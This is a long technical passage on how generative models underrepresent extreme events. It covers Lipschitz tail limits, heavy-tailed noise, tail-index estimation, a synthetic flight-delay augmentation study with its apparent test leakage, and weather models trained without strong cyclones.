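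To turn a normal variable into a Cauchy variable exactly, a network would have to map 2 to about 14, 3 to about 236, and 5 to about 1.1 million. Its slope would be nearly 6 million at 5 and would keep growing without bound, so no Lipschitz function can perform this transformation.

### Which generators the theorem covers

Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz function of a light-tailed input has a light-tailed output in any number of dimensions. They studied normalizing flows, which are generators built from invertible functions so that a program can calculate the exact probability density of any record. They trained a well-known flow, Real-NVP, on data with a much heavier tail than the flow's input noise, and measured each tail with a coefficient that is larger for heavier tails. The coefficient was 0.15 for the noise, 0.81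 for the data and 0.15 for the trained flow's output.

Most generators use dozens of noise variables, and this weakens the simple proof. The length of a vector of 100 standard normal numbers is typically about 10, so with L = 10 the proof allows outputs of around 100 as a matter of routine. Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, use a stronger result, the Gaussian concentration theorem, whose bound does not depend on the number of noise variables:

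P(|f(z) − average of f(z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−t²/(2L²)).

With L = 10, the output strays 50 or more from its average at most about 7 times in a million. (Their paper gives the exponent as −2t²/L², which can't be right. With f(z) = z, it would mean that a normal variable lies beyond ±2 less than 0.1 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 4.6 per cent.)

In *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, Tam and Dunson (2025) extended the bound to outputs with many components and to other common kinds of noise, including uniform noise. They also trained GANs of several depths on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. The generated points matched the centre of the distribution well but included no outliers. A GAN trained on 16 years of daily returns for two American share indices learned that the indices move together, but its returns were much more concentrated than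 the real ones.

VAEs need a separate argument because many of them add noise a second time. The decoder turns the latent variables z into a mean μ(z) and a spread σ(z), and the program outputs μ(z) + σ(z) · ε, where ε is another normal variable. A large z can increase the spread, so the two sources of noise can multiply each other. Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023) prove in *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* that each output variable is still light-tailed if z and ε are both normal and the networks for μ and σ are piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. But developers often let a network output the logarithm of the spread to keep the spread from being negative. The proof then no longer applies, because the spread is the exponential of the network's output, which is not a Lipschitz function.

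### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes the limit infinitely far into the tail, and a generator can be accurate over a long range before that. Suppose a network maps normal noise exactly to the Cauchy distribution up to the 99th percentile, which is about 32, and the slope of the map there is about 85. If the network then continues in a straight line at that slope, the value it exceeds once in 1,000 draws is about 97 instead of 318, and once in 10,000 draws about 150 instead of 3,183. A tester who compared only the 99th percentiles would find no error.

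With a larger Lipschitz constant, a generator can match the tail further out before it becomes too thin. Following the exact mapping from noise to data out to the 1-in-10,000 level takes a slope of about 12,600, which four layers could provide if each stretched distances by a factor of 11. The theorem therefore does not by itself explain why a particular generator misses 1-in-10,000 events. The small influence of rare events on ordinary training, which *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) also points out, is probably just as important, because it means that training does little to produce the steep slopes the network would need.

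The theorem also applies only to large numerical values. A picture of a horse on a motorway has pixels no brighter than those of any other picture, so a generator with thin tails could produce one. Many failures that matter for safety are rare kinds of event like this, and the theorem implies nothing about them. It also doesn't show a fault in the generator when the real quantity is itself light-tailed.

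### Diffusion models

A diffusion model usually adds a little fresh noise at each of its many denoising steps. Tam and Dunson treat all the random numbers used as one long input and the whole chain of steps as one function. If each step is Lipschitz, so is the chain, and the output is light-tailed. But the chain's Lipschitz constant is the product of the constants for the steps. If each of 1,000 steps stretches distances by just 1 per cent, the product is about 21,000, and the bound rules out almost nothing that a tester would care about. The diffusion model that Tam and Dunson trained on Cauchy data did lack outliers, although the bound alone gave little reason to expect this.

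The starting point for generation causes a further problem. In training, a program adds normal noise to real records until they look like pure noise, and the network learns to reverse the process. Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, point out that heavy-tailed data remain heavy-tailed after any finite amount of added noise. A loss of a million is still close to a million after the program adds noise of ordinary size. But the trained model starts generating data from normal noise, which has no such values.

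Fassina and colleagues bound the model's total error by a sum that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noised data and the starting noise. This divergence is infinite only if the data have infinite variance, as with the Cauchy distribution, although they treat it as infinite for heavy-tailed data in general. It is finite for Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of share returns. To fix the mismatch, they train a normalizing flow with suitable tails to imitate the noised data, start the diffusion model from the flow's output, and stop slightly before all the noise is gone. They prove that the result can come arbitrarily close to any distribution if both networks are accurate enough.

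More encouragingly, *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (Yu, 2026) proves that an ordinary diffusion model with normal noise converges to a heavy-tailed distribution as the number of training records grows, though the rate depends on the tail when the tail follows a power law. This does not contradict Tam and Dunson, because Yu measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A model that loses everything beyond the 1-in-10,000 level but is otherwise right has a total variation error of only 0.0001. Each model in the sequence can therefore be light-tailed, while the point at which its tail becomes too thin moves further out as the training records increase.

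### The generalized Pareto distribution and the tail index

The proposed repairs mostly rely on the generalized Pareto distribution, the curve that extreme value theory supplies for values above a high threshold u. Its formula is

P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ depends on the units and the threshold, and the shape parameter ξ determines the kind of tail. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a distance σ/|ξ| above the threshold. As ξ approaches zero the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive the tail is a power law, and the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as 1/x^α, where α = 1/ξ is the tail index. A smaller tail index means a heavier tail. The index is 1 for the Cauchy distribution and 3 for the t distribution with three degrees of freedom. (Some papers, including *Pareto GAN*, use "tail index" for ξ itself.)

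A common way to get larger values is to train the generator on the logarithms of the data and take the exponential of its output. With normal noise, this gives a lognormal tail, which counts as heavy but has ξ = 0 and falls faster than any power law. On the Cauchy mixture, Huster and colleagues found that such a generator did better than one with plain normal output but still produced too few extreme values.

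### Heavy-tailed noise

If a network can't make the tail of its noise heavier, the developer can feed it noise with a heavier tail. Pareto GAN draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 and feeds the network z = (U^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ, which follows the generalized Pareto distribution with tail index ξ. With ξ = 1, for example, a U of 0.001 gives a z of 999. Far from zero, a ReLU network only scales and shifts its input, so the output has the same tail index as the noise unless the network cuts the tail off.

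Huster and colleagues estimated ξ from the training data and compared four generators on real datasets, including the intervals between 136 million keystrokes and the daily page views of Wikipedia articles. They trained the generators on less than a tenth of each dataset, so the test data contained more extreme values than the training data. The tail error in the table is the area between the real and generated tails on logarithmic scales.

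| Generator | Tail error, keystrokes | KS statistic, keystrokes | Tail error, Wikipedia | KS statistic, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.8 | 0.017 | 10.3 | 0.025 |
| Normal noise | 59.5 | 0.020 | 8.6 | 0.023 |
| Normal noise, exponential output | 41.0 | 0.014 | 9.5 | 0.019 |
| Pareto noise | 21.1 | 0.013 | 4.5 | 0.017 |

On each dataset, the generator fed with Pareto noise had about half the tail error of the next best generator. The improvement barely showed in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which fell from 0.014 to 0.013 on the keystroke data.

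Heavy-tailed noise also required a different loss function. GANs often learn by reducing a distance between the real and the generated data, and this distance can be infinite when the data have no mean. Huster and colleagues kept the average finite by replacing each difference |x − y| with the root |x − y|^(1/γ), where γ is larger than ξ. On invented data with 1,000 variables, a generator with Pareto noise and this loss had an average tail error of 28. With the ordinary loss, the error was 197, worse than the 132 of a generator with normal noise.

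A generator can also misrepresent how extremes occur together. Lafon and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network receives n independent heavy-tailed noise variables, its most extreme outputs line up along at most n directions, because an extreme output nearly always comes from one noise variable so large that the others barely matter. With two noise variables, a generator of floods on five rivers would have at most two patterns for its very largest floods, each with fixed proportions between the rivers. It could produce floods of the right size on each river and still get their combinations badly wrong.

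Lafon and colleagues' own VAE generates an event's size and its proportions separately. It generates the size from a latent variable with a heavy-tailed inverse gamma distribution, and a second VAE with normal noise generates the proportions. They tested the method on the five-dimensional distribution mentioned earlier, with its 250 training records. When they gave the VAE the true tail index of 1.5, its loss on event sizes was 0.88 on the training data and 1.12 on the test data. When it had to learn the index, the test loss was 1.15. An ordinary VAE had a training loss of 1.21 and an infinite test loss, because it gave practically no probability to some sizes in the test data. This is good evidence that the method can extrapolate when the data follow a power law, as these did by construction.

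The evidence for diffusion models is less favourable. In *E4GEN* (2026), an ordinary diffusion model produced a lighter tail than the real data, and one that used heavy-tailed noise produced a heavier tail. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) reports a broader comparison. On simulated heavy-tailed data with 150 variables and 25,000 training records, models with normal noise did about as well as models with heavy-tailed noise up to the 99th percentile, and better at the 99.99th. One of the heavy-tailed models gave nearly the same tails when the researchers set its network's output to zero, so its tail came from the noise and depended little on the data. Both heavy-tailed models learned useful tails on one-dimensional wildfire data, which suggests that part of their difficulty is learning many variables from few records.

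Cherkaoui and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. In the heavy-tailed model they analyse, the mismatch between the noised data and the starting noise shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but errors in the trained network can add up over those steps. They acknowledge that their bounds for the two kinds of model rest on different assumptions, so the theory does not establish which is more accurate.

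Their test with images is evidence against the suggestion that heavy-tailed noise helps a generator cover rare kinds of event. They trained the models on 100 classes of small pictures, with ten times as many pictures in the largest class as in the smallest. A model with normal noise produced acceptable pictures from the rare classes at 56 per cent of their frequency in the real test data. The two models with heavy-tailed noise did so at 11 and 6 per cent. Each model had only one final training run, but the difference is large.

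### Adding the tail at the end

Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, argue that heavy-tailed noise is the wrong place to start, because enormous inputs make a neural network hard to train. They keep the normal noise and add one last layer that isn't Lipschitz. For a value z from the flow, this layer calculates the probability q that a standard normal variable exceeds |z| in size, and outputs

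μ + σ · (q^(−λ) − 1)/λ

if z is positive, with a minus sign before σ if z is negative. Here μ and σ set the location and scale, and λ plays the part of ξ. With μ = 0 and σ = λ = 1, the layer turns 2 into about 21 and 5 into about 1.7 million. The developer can learn λ along with the rest of the network or estimate it beforehand and fix it. Even a fixed λ does not quite settle the tail index, because the flow underneath can stretch the normal tail before it reaches the last layer. A stretch of 10 per cent raises the final shape parameter by 21 per cent.

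Another approach is to transform the data before training. In *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, Pachebat (2026) replaces each value x with ln(1 + |x|), keeping the sign of x, and reverses the transformation after generation. If X follows a Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = x^(−α), then P(ln X > y) = P(X > e^y) = e^(−αy), so the logarithm has an exponential tail. The generator is trained on the transformed values with flow matching, in which a network learns the velocities that gradually move points from normally distributed noise to the data. "Tail annealing" describes how the tail changes along this path in the original units. Halfway between data and noise, the method has in effect taken the square root of each large value, which doubles the tail index, and the tail continues to get lighter towards the noise.

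Pachebat tested the method, Log-FM, on invented data in which 70 per cent of the variables had power-law tails. Each test used 10,000 training records, and the tail indices ranged from 1.5 to 2.5. The table gives the median relative error in expected shortfall at the 99 per cent level and the share of runs at the heaviest tail that Pachebat classed as catastrophic failures.

| Method | Shortfall error, 10 variables (%) | Shortfall error, 100 variables (%) | Failures, 10 variables (%) | Failures, 100 variables (%) |
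|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the data (Log-FM) | 22.8 | 27.0 | 14 | 2 |
| Output layer, learned index | 49.4 | 68.0 | 32 | 46 |
| Output layer, index fixed beforehand | 88.0 | 81.7 | 58 | 54 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 41.5 | 70.5 | 8 | 59 |

The logarithm clearly performed best, although an error of a quarter is still large for a bank. The rival methods were normalizing flows, so some of the logarithm's advantage may come from flow matching. The output-layer methods were slightly better at reproducing which variables are extreme together when there were 50 or 100 variables. Pachebat reports that every method performs poorly when the tail index is below 1, and the main tests included no distribution with tails as heavy as the Cauchy's.

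The method only partly avoids the limit set by the Lipschitz theorem, although Pachebat describes it as a way round it. The network still has to turn normal noise into an exponential tail, which no Lipschitz function can do exactly. Far enough out, its output has a normal tail, and reversing the logarithm makes this lognormal, with ξ = 0, as Huster and colleagues showed for GANs. But the task is much easier. To produce an exponential variable with an average of 1, the network needs a slope of only about 5 at z = 5, compared with nearly 6 million for the Cauchy distribution. It can therefore follow the right curve well beyond the rarest event in most datasets. It can still fail, though, and in the 1,000-variable test by Huster and colleagues, the GAN with exponential output had a tail error of 216, the worst of the four generators.

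### Estimating the tail index from few extremes

Pareto noise and the output layer both need a value for the tail index, which the developer supplies or the network learns. Log-FM uses an estimate of the index to decide which variables to transform, but not to generate data. The usual tool is the Hill estimator, which estimates ξ by dividing each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averaging the logarithms of the ratios. For a power-law tail, these logarithms are exponentially distributed with mean ξ, so the estimate has a relative standard error of 1/√k.

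With 250 records, about a year of trading days, a developer might estimate ξ from the largest 25, which gives a standard error of 20 per cent. If the true tail index is 1.5, ξ is about 0.67, and estimates within two standard errors run from 0.40 to 0.93. To extrapolate from the 1-in-10 level to the 1-in-10,000 level, the developer multiplies the threshold by 1,000^ξ, which is 100 for the true ξ but about 16 at the low end of the range and about 630 at the high end. Two equally careful developers could therefore generate extreme losses that differ by a factor of 40.

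Learning the index during training does not add extreme records. The VAE that learned its index from 250 records had nearly the same test loss as the one that received the true value, but average loss is a weak check on the far tail. Using more of the data for the Hill estimate reduces the random error but includes values too ordinary to follow the power law. The Hill estimator also returns a finite tail index for data with no power-law tail. In Pachebat's tests, it gave about 6 for normally distributed variables.

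Log-FM transforms a variable if its estimated index is below 4. This threshold separated the two kinds of variable perfectly in those tests, but real data can lie closer to it. Pachebat estimates an index of about 3.7 for a set of American share returns. If such an estimate were based on 100 extreme values, its standard error would be about 0.4. Another sample from the same market could easily give an estimate above 4.

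Adding records narrows the range only slowly. In the example with a true index of 1.5, narrowing it at the 1-in-10,000 level from a factor of 40 to a factor of two would take about 700 extreme values, which requires about 7,000 independent records. Collecting that many daily market records would take 28 years, and the tail may change in that time.

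## Synthetic flight records with extreme cases added deliberately

Heavy-tailed noise and similar repairs work on numbers. A flight record also contains an airline, an aircraft and two airports, which are categories and can't be extrapolated. *TailBooster* (Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra, 2026) uses a simpler repair. It selects the extreme flights, trains extra generators on those alone, and adds their output to an ordinary synthetic dataset. The method does not fit a generalized Pareto distribution or assume anything about the shape of the tail.

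The data come from the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics and cover 60,767 flights into and out of New York State in January 2023. Aly and colleagues wanted to help other models predict air time, from take-off to landing, and arrival delay, which is negative if a flight lands early. They left out cancelled and diverted flights, so the data they started with lacked some of the worst disruptions.

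### Which flights count as extreme

Aly and colleagues identified extreme flights with a standard rule from the statistician John Tukey. Let Q1 be the arrival delay that a quarter of the flights fall below, and Q3 the delay that three-quarters fall below, with early arrivals counted as negative delays. A flight is extreme if its delay is more than 1.5 · (Q3 − Q1) below Q1 or above Q3. Their limits are 65.5 minutes early and 58.5 minutes late, which implies that the middle half of the flights landed between 19 minutes early and 12 minutes late, a range of 31 minutes.

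The limits for air time are −70 and 282 minutes. Air time can't be negative, so only long flights count as extreme, and most of them are probably normal. A flight from New York to Los Angeles usually exceeds the upper limit because it spends more than five hours in the air. A flight to Boston that circles for two hours before landing is much more unusual, but it doesn't count as extreme because it takes less than three hours.

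These extremes are not very rare either. The rule selected 3,726 flights for air time (6.1 per cent) and 5,470 for delay (9.0 per cent). It would select 0.7 per cent of normally distributed data.

### Why conditioning on a rare class often fails

Aly and colleagues trained three tabular variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are adapted to tables that mix numbers with categories. They trained one on all the flights and the other two on one set of extreme cases each. It is more common to train a single conditional generator on all the data and then have it generate the rare class, but this often fails when the class has few examples, because conditioning adds no information.

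Rare records still have little weight in the average loss, so the generator may produce ordinary records even when the user requests rare ones. The developer can repeat the rare records during training, but this adds no new examples. Suppose there are five rare records, each with 30 irrelevant features that are equally likely to be yes or no. On average, about two of those features will match across all five records by chance, and the generator cannot distinguish these matches from the features that define the class.

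Aly and colleagues had a related problem with routes. Their generator sometimes paired airports that have no flights between them, so they tried a standard remedy, replacing the two airports with a single route label. But the 508 routes averaged only about 120 flights each, and the generator could no longer use what it learned about an airport on one route to improve its output on another. Large parts of the data were missing from the output, so they went back to separate airports and removed the impossible routes afterwards.

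Training a separate generator on extremes prevents ordinary flights from dominating the training, but it still needs enough examples. Here it had thousands, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform for an event with only 20 records. Even among 5,470 extreme delays, the most severe 1 per cent are only 55 flights, and the generator can underrepresent these just as an ordinary generator underrepresents the extremes in its data. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that small sets of extremes may limit variety, and suggest testing simpler methods such as SMOTE when there are too few records to train a generator.

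### Removing impossible flights

Aly and colleagues drew 1.2 times as many records from each generator as it had trained on, to allow for losses. A route filter then discarded every synthetic flight between a pair of airports with no real flight between them in the data. The filter kept 62,803 of the about 72,920 records from the main generator, and these form the ordinary synthetic dataset.

The next filter uses autoencoders, which compress a record and rebuild it as a VAE does, but without the random draw. They learned from four features of the real flights: the two airports, the distance and the air time. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar combinations accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a 30-minute flight to California should produce a large error. The program discards a synthetic flight if its error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on real flights. This removed another 3,091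 records from the main generator's output and left 59,712. The generator for extreme air times produced about 4,471 records, of which 3,688 passed both filters, and the generator for extreme delays produced about 6,564, of which 4,935 passed.

The augmented synthetic dataset combines these 8,623 records with the 59,712 synthetic records, and the augmented real dataset combines the same 8,623 with the real flights. Aly and colleagues trained six kinds of prediction model on the extreme flights in each dataset and tested them on extreme real flights. The last two columns show the range of average errors across the six models.

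| Dataset | Flights | Extreme air times | Extreme delays | Error, air time (minutes) | Error, delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60,767 | 3,726 | 5,470 | 6.3–9.9 | 11.5–32.9 |
| Ordinary synthetic | 62,803 | 2,751 | 5,136 | 19.4–23.6 | 34.4–47.6 |
| Augmented synthetic | 68,335 | 6,255 | 9,938 | 10.2–12.2 | 14.9–34.0 |
| Augmented real | 69,390 | 7,509 | 10,546 | 2.6–8.6 | 4.5–24.8 |

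Adding extreme cases to the synthetic data roughly halved the trained models' errors on air time and reduced their errors on delay by 29 to 57 per cent. These models were still less accurate than models trained on real flights. Augmented real data appeared to give the best results.

Adding extreme cases could worsen predictions for ordinary flights, but Aly and colleagues did not measure this effect. In the augmented real dataset, 15 per cent of flights have extreme delays, compared with 9 per cent in reality, so a model trained on the whole dataset would predict them too often unless the developer reweighted the records, as in importance sampling. Training a model only on extremes does not avoid the problem, because nobody knows at take-off which flights will have extreme delays.

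### How to measure tail coverage

The simplest measure is the share of records beyond a threshold. Extreme delays make up 9.0 per cent of the real flights and 8.2 per cent of the ordinary synthetic ones, so the ordinary generator produced them at 91 per cent of the real rate. It produced extreme air times at 71 per cent of the real rate.

This measure does not reflect how far beyond the threshold the records lie. The longest real delays lasted several hundred minutes, but the plots Aly and colleagues published show the ordinary synthetic delays concentrated well below that. A ratio of high quantiles would detect the problem. For example, if the 99th percentile of delay were 240 minutes in the real data and 90 in the synthetic data, the ratio would be 0.375, even if both datasets had the same share of flights beyond 58.5 minutes.

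Flights that are extreme in both air time and delay should be counted separately. The totals in the table imply that there are about 236 of them among the 8,623 added flights, assuming that each added flight is extreme in the quantity its generator was meant to supply. If the two kinds of extreme were independent, there would be about 635. Real long flights may be less prone to extreme delays, since they have more time to catch up, but Aly and colleagues do not give the number of real flights that were extreme in both.

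A synthetic dataset can have the right mean, variance and correlation but still lack the extremes. In this invented example, sets A and B each contain 1,000 flights. Every late or early flight is off schedule by 10 minutes in set A and by 100 minutes in set B.

| Departure and arrival | Flights in set A | Flights in set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both late | 400 | 4 |
| Both early | 400 | 4 |
| Leaves late, lands early | 100 | 1 |
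| Leaves early, lands late | 100 | 1 |
| Both exactly on time | 0 | 990 |

In both set A and set B, departure and arrival delays have a mean of 0, a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.6. But set A contains no delay longer than 10 minutes, so anyone who planned using set A would be unprepared for the longer delays in set B.

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes the usual checks for synthetic tables, which compare single columns and pairs of columns, test whether a classifier can tell real records from synthetic ones, and calculate α-precision. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) defines α-precision, P(α), as the share of synthetic records that fall inside the smallest region containing a fraction α of the real data. This region covers the most typical real records. Similarly, β-recall, R(β),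 is the share of real records inside the smallest region containing a fraction β of the synthetic data. For a perfect generator, P(α) = α and R(β) = β at every level. The integrated score for each measure is 1 minus twice the average gap from this ideal across all levels.

Suppose a generator never produces the least typical fraction p of records but is otherwise right. P(α) is α/(1 − p) up to α = 1 − p and 1 beyond that, while R(β) is β(1 − p). The average gap is p/2 in both cases, so both integrated scores are 1 − p. If p is 0.001, the generator scores 0.999 out of 1 on both measures even though it produces none of the rarest 1 in 1,000 records.

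Even this assumes that the scores work as intended. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of such measures on invented data where they knew the right answer, and every measure failed many of the tests. Integrated β-recall failed both versions of a test in which the synthetic data gradually lose nine of ten clusters. With 64 variables, the best integrated α-precision a generator could achieve was about 0.5, which indicates poor data when there are fewer variables. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

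Classifiers are a more useful test of synthetic data when they are applied only to the extremes. Aly and colleagues trained a random forest to tell real flights with extreme air times from synthetic ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.89 on the ordinary synthetic data and 0.62 on the augmented data, where guessing would score 0.5. For extreme delays, it fell from 0.88 to 0.65. The extra generators produced more realistic extremes, but the classifier could still distinguish them from real ones better than by guessing.

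Aly and colleagues trained six models on synthetic data and tested them on real extremes. This method comes closer to measuring the data's practical value, but it is fair only if the generator was not trained on the test records.

### Were the test flights independent?

The procedure that Aly and colleagues describe does not keep training and test flights separate. They split only the real dataset into training and test flights. The extra generators learned from all the extreme flights, and the augmented real dataset contains every real flight. Unless they removed the test flights at a step they do not mention, the models trained on augmented real data were tested on flights that were also in their training data.

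The published errors allow a rough check of whether the test flights were in the training data. A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on records drawn at random with replacement, so about 37 per cent of the trees train without any given record. A fully grown tree normally returns the exact answer for a flight it trained on. If the test flights were in the training data, the forest's error would fall to about 37 per cent of its former value, even if the synthetic flights didn't help. The nearest-neighbours model averages the most similar training flights, usually five. One of these would be the test flight itself, so the model's error would fall to about 80 per cent of its former value.

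| Model and quantity | Error, real data (minutes) | Expected if test flights leaked (minutes) | Error, augmented real data (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, air time | 6.34 | 2.33 | 2.57 |
| Random forest, delay | 12.09 | 4.45 | 4.49 |
| Nearest neighbours, air time | 9.88 | 7.90 | 7.89 |
| Nearest neighbours, delay | 32.93 | 26.34 | 24.77 |

The match is close enough to suggest that leaked test flights caused most of the improvement. The calculation assumes common default settings, so it doesn't prove this, but Aly and colleagues plan to release their code, which should settle the question.

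The comparison between the two synthetic datasets is more credible. The extra generators were also trained on the test flights, but Aly and colleagues found no near-copies of real flights among the synthetic extremes. So the added extremes probably helped, though perhaps by less than the difference in the table.

Leakage of this kind has misled other researchers. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) examined studies that predicted premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. The public dataset had 300 pregnancies, only 38 of which ended early. Eleven studies appeared to have generated extra cases before separating the test set, so that some training records were blends of test records. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), near-perfect scores in more than 20 studies of premature birth fell sharply once the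 data were split first. Of the 71 studies proposing oversampling methods that the same review examined, 36 do not report whether they kept the test data out when generating new cases.

Splitting the flights first would not make the training and test sets fully independent. A storm delays hundreds of flights at once, and an aircraft that runs late in the morning is often still late in the evening. On 11 January 2023, a failure in a Federal Aviation Administration computer system halted departures across the United States for part of the morning. Aly and colleagues shuffled the flights before splitting them, so flights delayed by the same event could end up in both sets. The models also received each aircraft's tail number and its departure delay, which makes a late arrival much easier to predict. Testing on flights from a different month would show whether the synthetic extremes help the models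 predict delays with other causes.

### What the filters delete

A generator that learns from delays in one January in New York will reproduce whatever those delays had in common, such as winter weather. The filters then remove much of what would be new. A route filter based on the summer 2001 timetable would have rejected the transatlantic flights that landed at Gander in Newfoundland when the United States closed its airspace on 11 September. Aly and colleagues also checked that no generated number lay outside the range of the real data, so a delay longer than any in January 2023 would count as a fault.

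The autoencoder filter would discard even perfect synthetic copies of some real flights. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of the errors on real flights, so about 608 of the 60,767 real flights exceed it. The Boston flight that circled for two hours is probably one of them, because its air time does not fit its distance.

The published totals also imply that the filter removed 10 per cent of the main generator's extreme air times (279 of 2,751) but less than 5 per cent of its other flights. This may be because the generator made more errors on long flights. Aly and colleagues judged validity by looking at plots, so they have no count of how many deleted flights were really impossible.

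Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, show that checking synthetic records against the data that produced them can be misleading. The usual check for a synthetic record of a rare class is whether the nearest real record belongs to that class, but the nearest one is often a record that the generator used to make it. On three medical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of 91 generating methods passed this check. When they instead generated records from half of the data and compared them with the other half, none of the methods passed. This second check is strict, and many real records of the rare class also fail it where the classes overlap. One method, which members of the same group had designed earlier, used the original check to select its output. All of its records passed that check, but up to 88 per cent failed the stricter one.

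TailBooster's filter could be tested in a similar way, by applying the autoencoders to real extreme flights from another month. They should reject about 1 per cent of these flights. A much higher rate would mean that the filter was deleting flights that can happen.

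## A weather model trained without the strongest hurricanes

Researchers can't check a generator against a storm that has never happened, but they can leave real storms out of the training data and see whether the model still produces them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones, the family of storms that includes hurricanes and typhoons, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records.

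The weather model was FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the world's atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Each prediction becomes the next input, so a forecast can run for many days. Small changes to the starting state produce different forecasts, which together form an ensemble. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

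### Removing strong storms everywhere

The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the training data. To check whether having less data was itself a problem, they made a second dataset of the same size by removing moments at random but keeping every strong cyclone. They trained five copies of the model on each dataset.

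The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5, although ERA5 underestimates cyclone strength and more than 20 real storms reached Category 5 in those years. For each training set, five copies of the model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm.

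One of the storms was 2023's Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The models trained on strong cyclones forecast this about a day late, but almost all their forecasts had the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa. The model trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover. None of its 255 forecasts had the pressure falling below 980 hPa in five days.

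The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the model strengthened the storm for about a day, but then the strengthening almost stopped, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after, the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, and the model weakened it. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the model had become unstable and was about to break down.

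The shortage of data was not the cause, because the model that lost a random quarter of its data did about as well as the one that kept everything. The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because the model trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. But an emergency planner relying on it would have prepared for a Category 3 hurricane when a Category 5 was coming.

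### Removing strong storms from one ocean

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data for just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, and tested the resulting models on Category 5 storms in that region. These models did much better, forecasting that every test storm would strengthen, from both starting points. For many storms, the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, the model matched the fully trained one on 3 of 13 storms. It did worse on the rest, perhaps because it had trained on fewer intense cyclones.

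The model applied what it had learned about strong cyclones in other oceans. It could instead have learned that they don't occur in the ocean where its training data had none, because the input implicitly reveals the location. When strong cyclones were missing everywhere, the model could not extrapolate from weaker storms to much stronger ones.

Examples from elsewhere help only if they are the right kind of storm. The dataset without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but they were outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Winds in the tropics get markedly stronger as the pressure drops below 1,000 hPa, but outside the tropics low pressure often comes with light winds. The training data therefore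 included pressures this low, but not together with the other features of a tropical cyclone.

A later study by Sun, Hassanzadeh and others calls this transfer between regions "translocation". The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes the study's main example, the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice as heavy as any rain in their training data for that region. The training data did include heavier rain from other regions.

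The cyclone experiment covered only one model, first published in 2022, and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way, but note that models may be able to learn some other extremes from weaker examples. Repeating the test would take a lot of computing, since training the 25 versions of the model took about 700 GPU-days.

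### Reading risk from artificial years

Learned weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, so researchers can simulate far more weather than anyone has recorded. For *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), Mahesh, Collins and colleagues ran 7,424 forecasts of 15 days each, starting from each day of summer 2023, for about 28,050 simulated years in total. For each day, they ran 29 separately trained copies of a model from 256 starting states each.

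Mahesh and colleagues then compared the forecasts with ERA5. Ten days ahead, the range of the ensemble contained almost 99 per cent of the real values. The range of 7,424 forecasts drawn from exactly the right distribution would contain about 99.9 per cent, even under their strict counting rule. The real weather therefore fell outside the range more than ten times as often as it should have.

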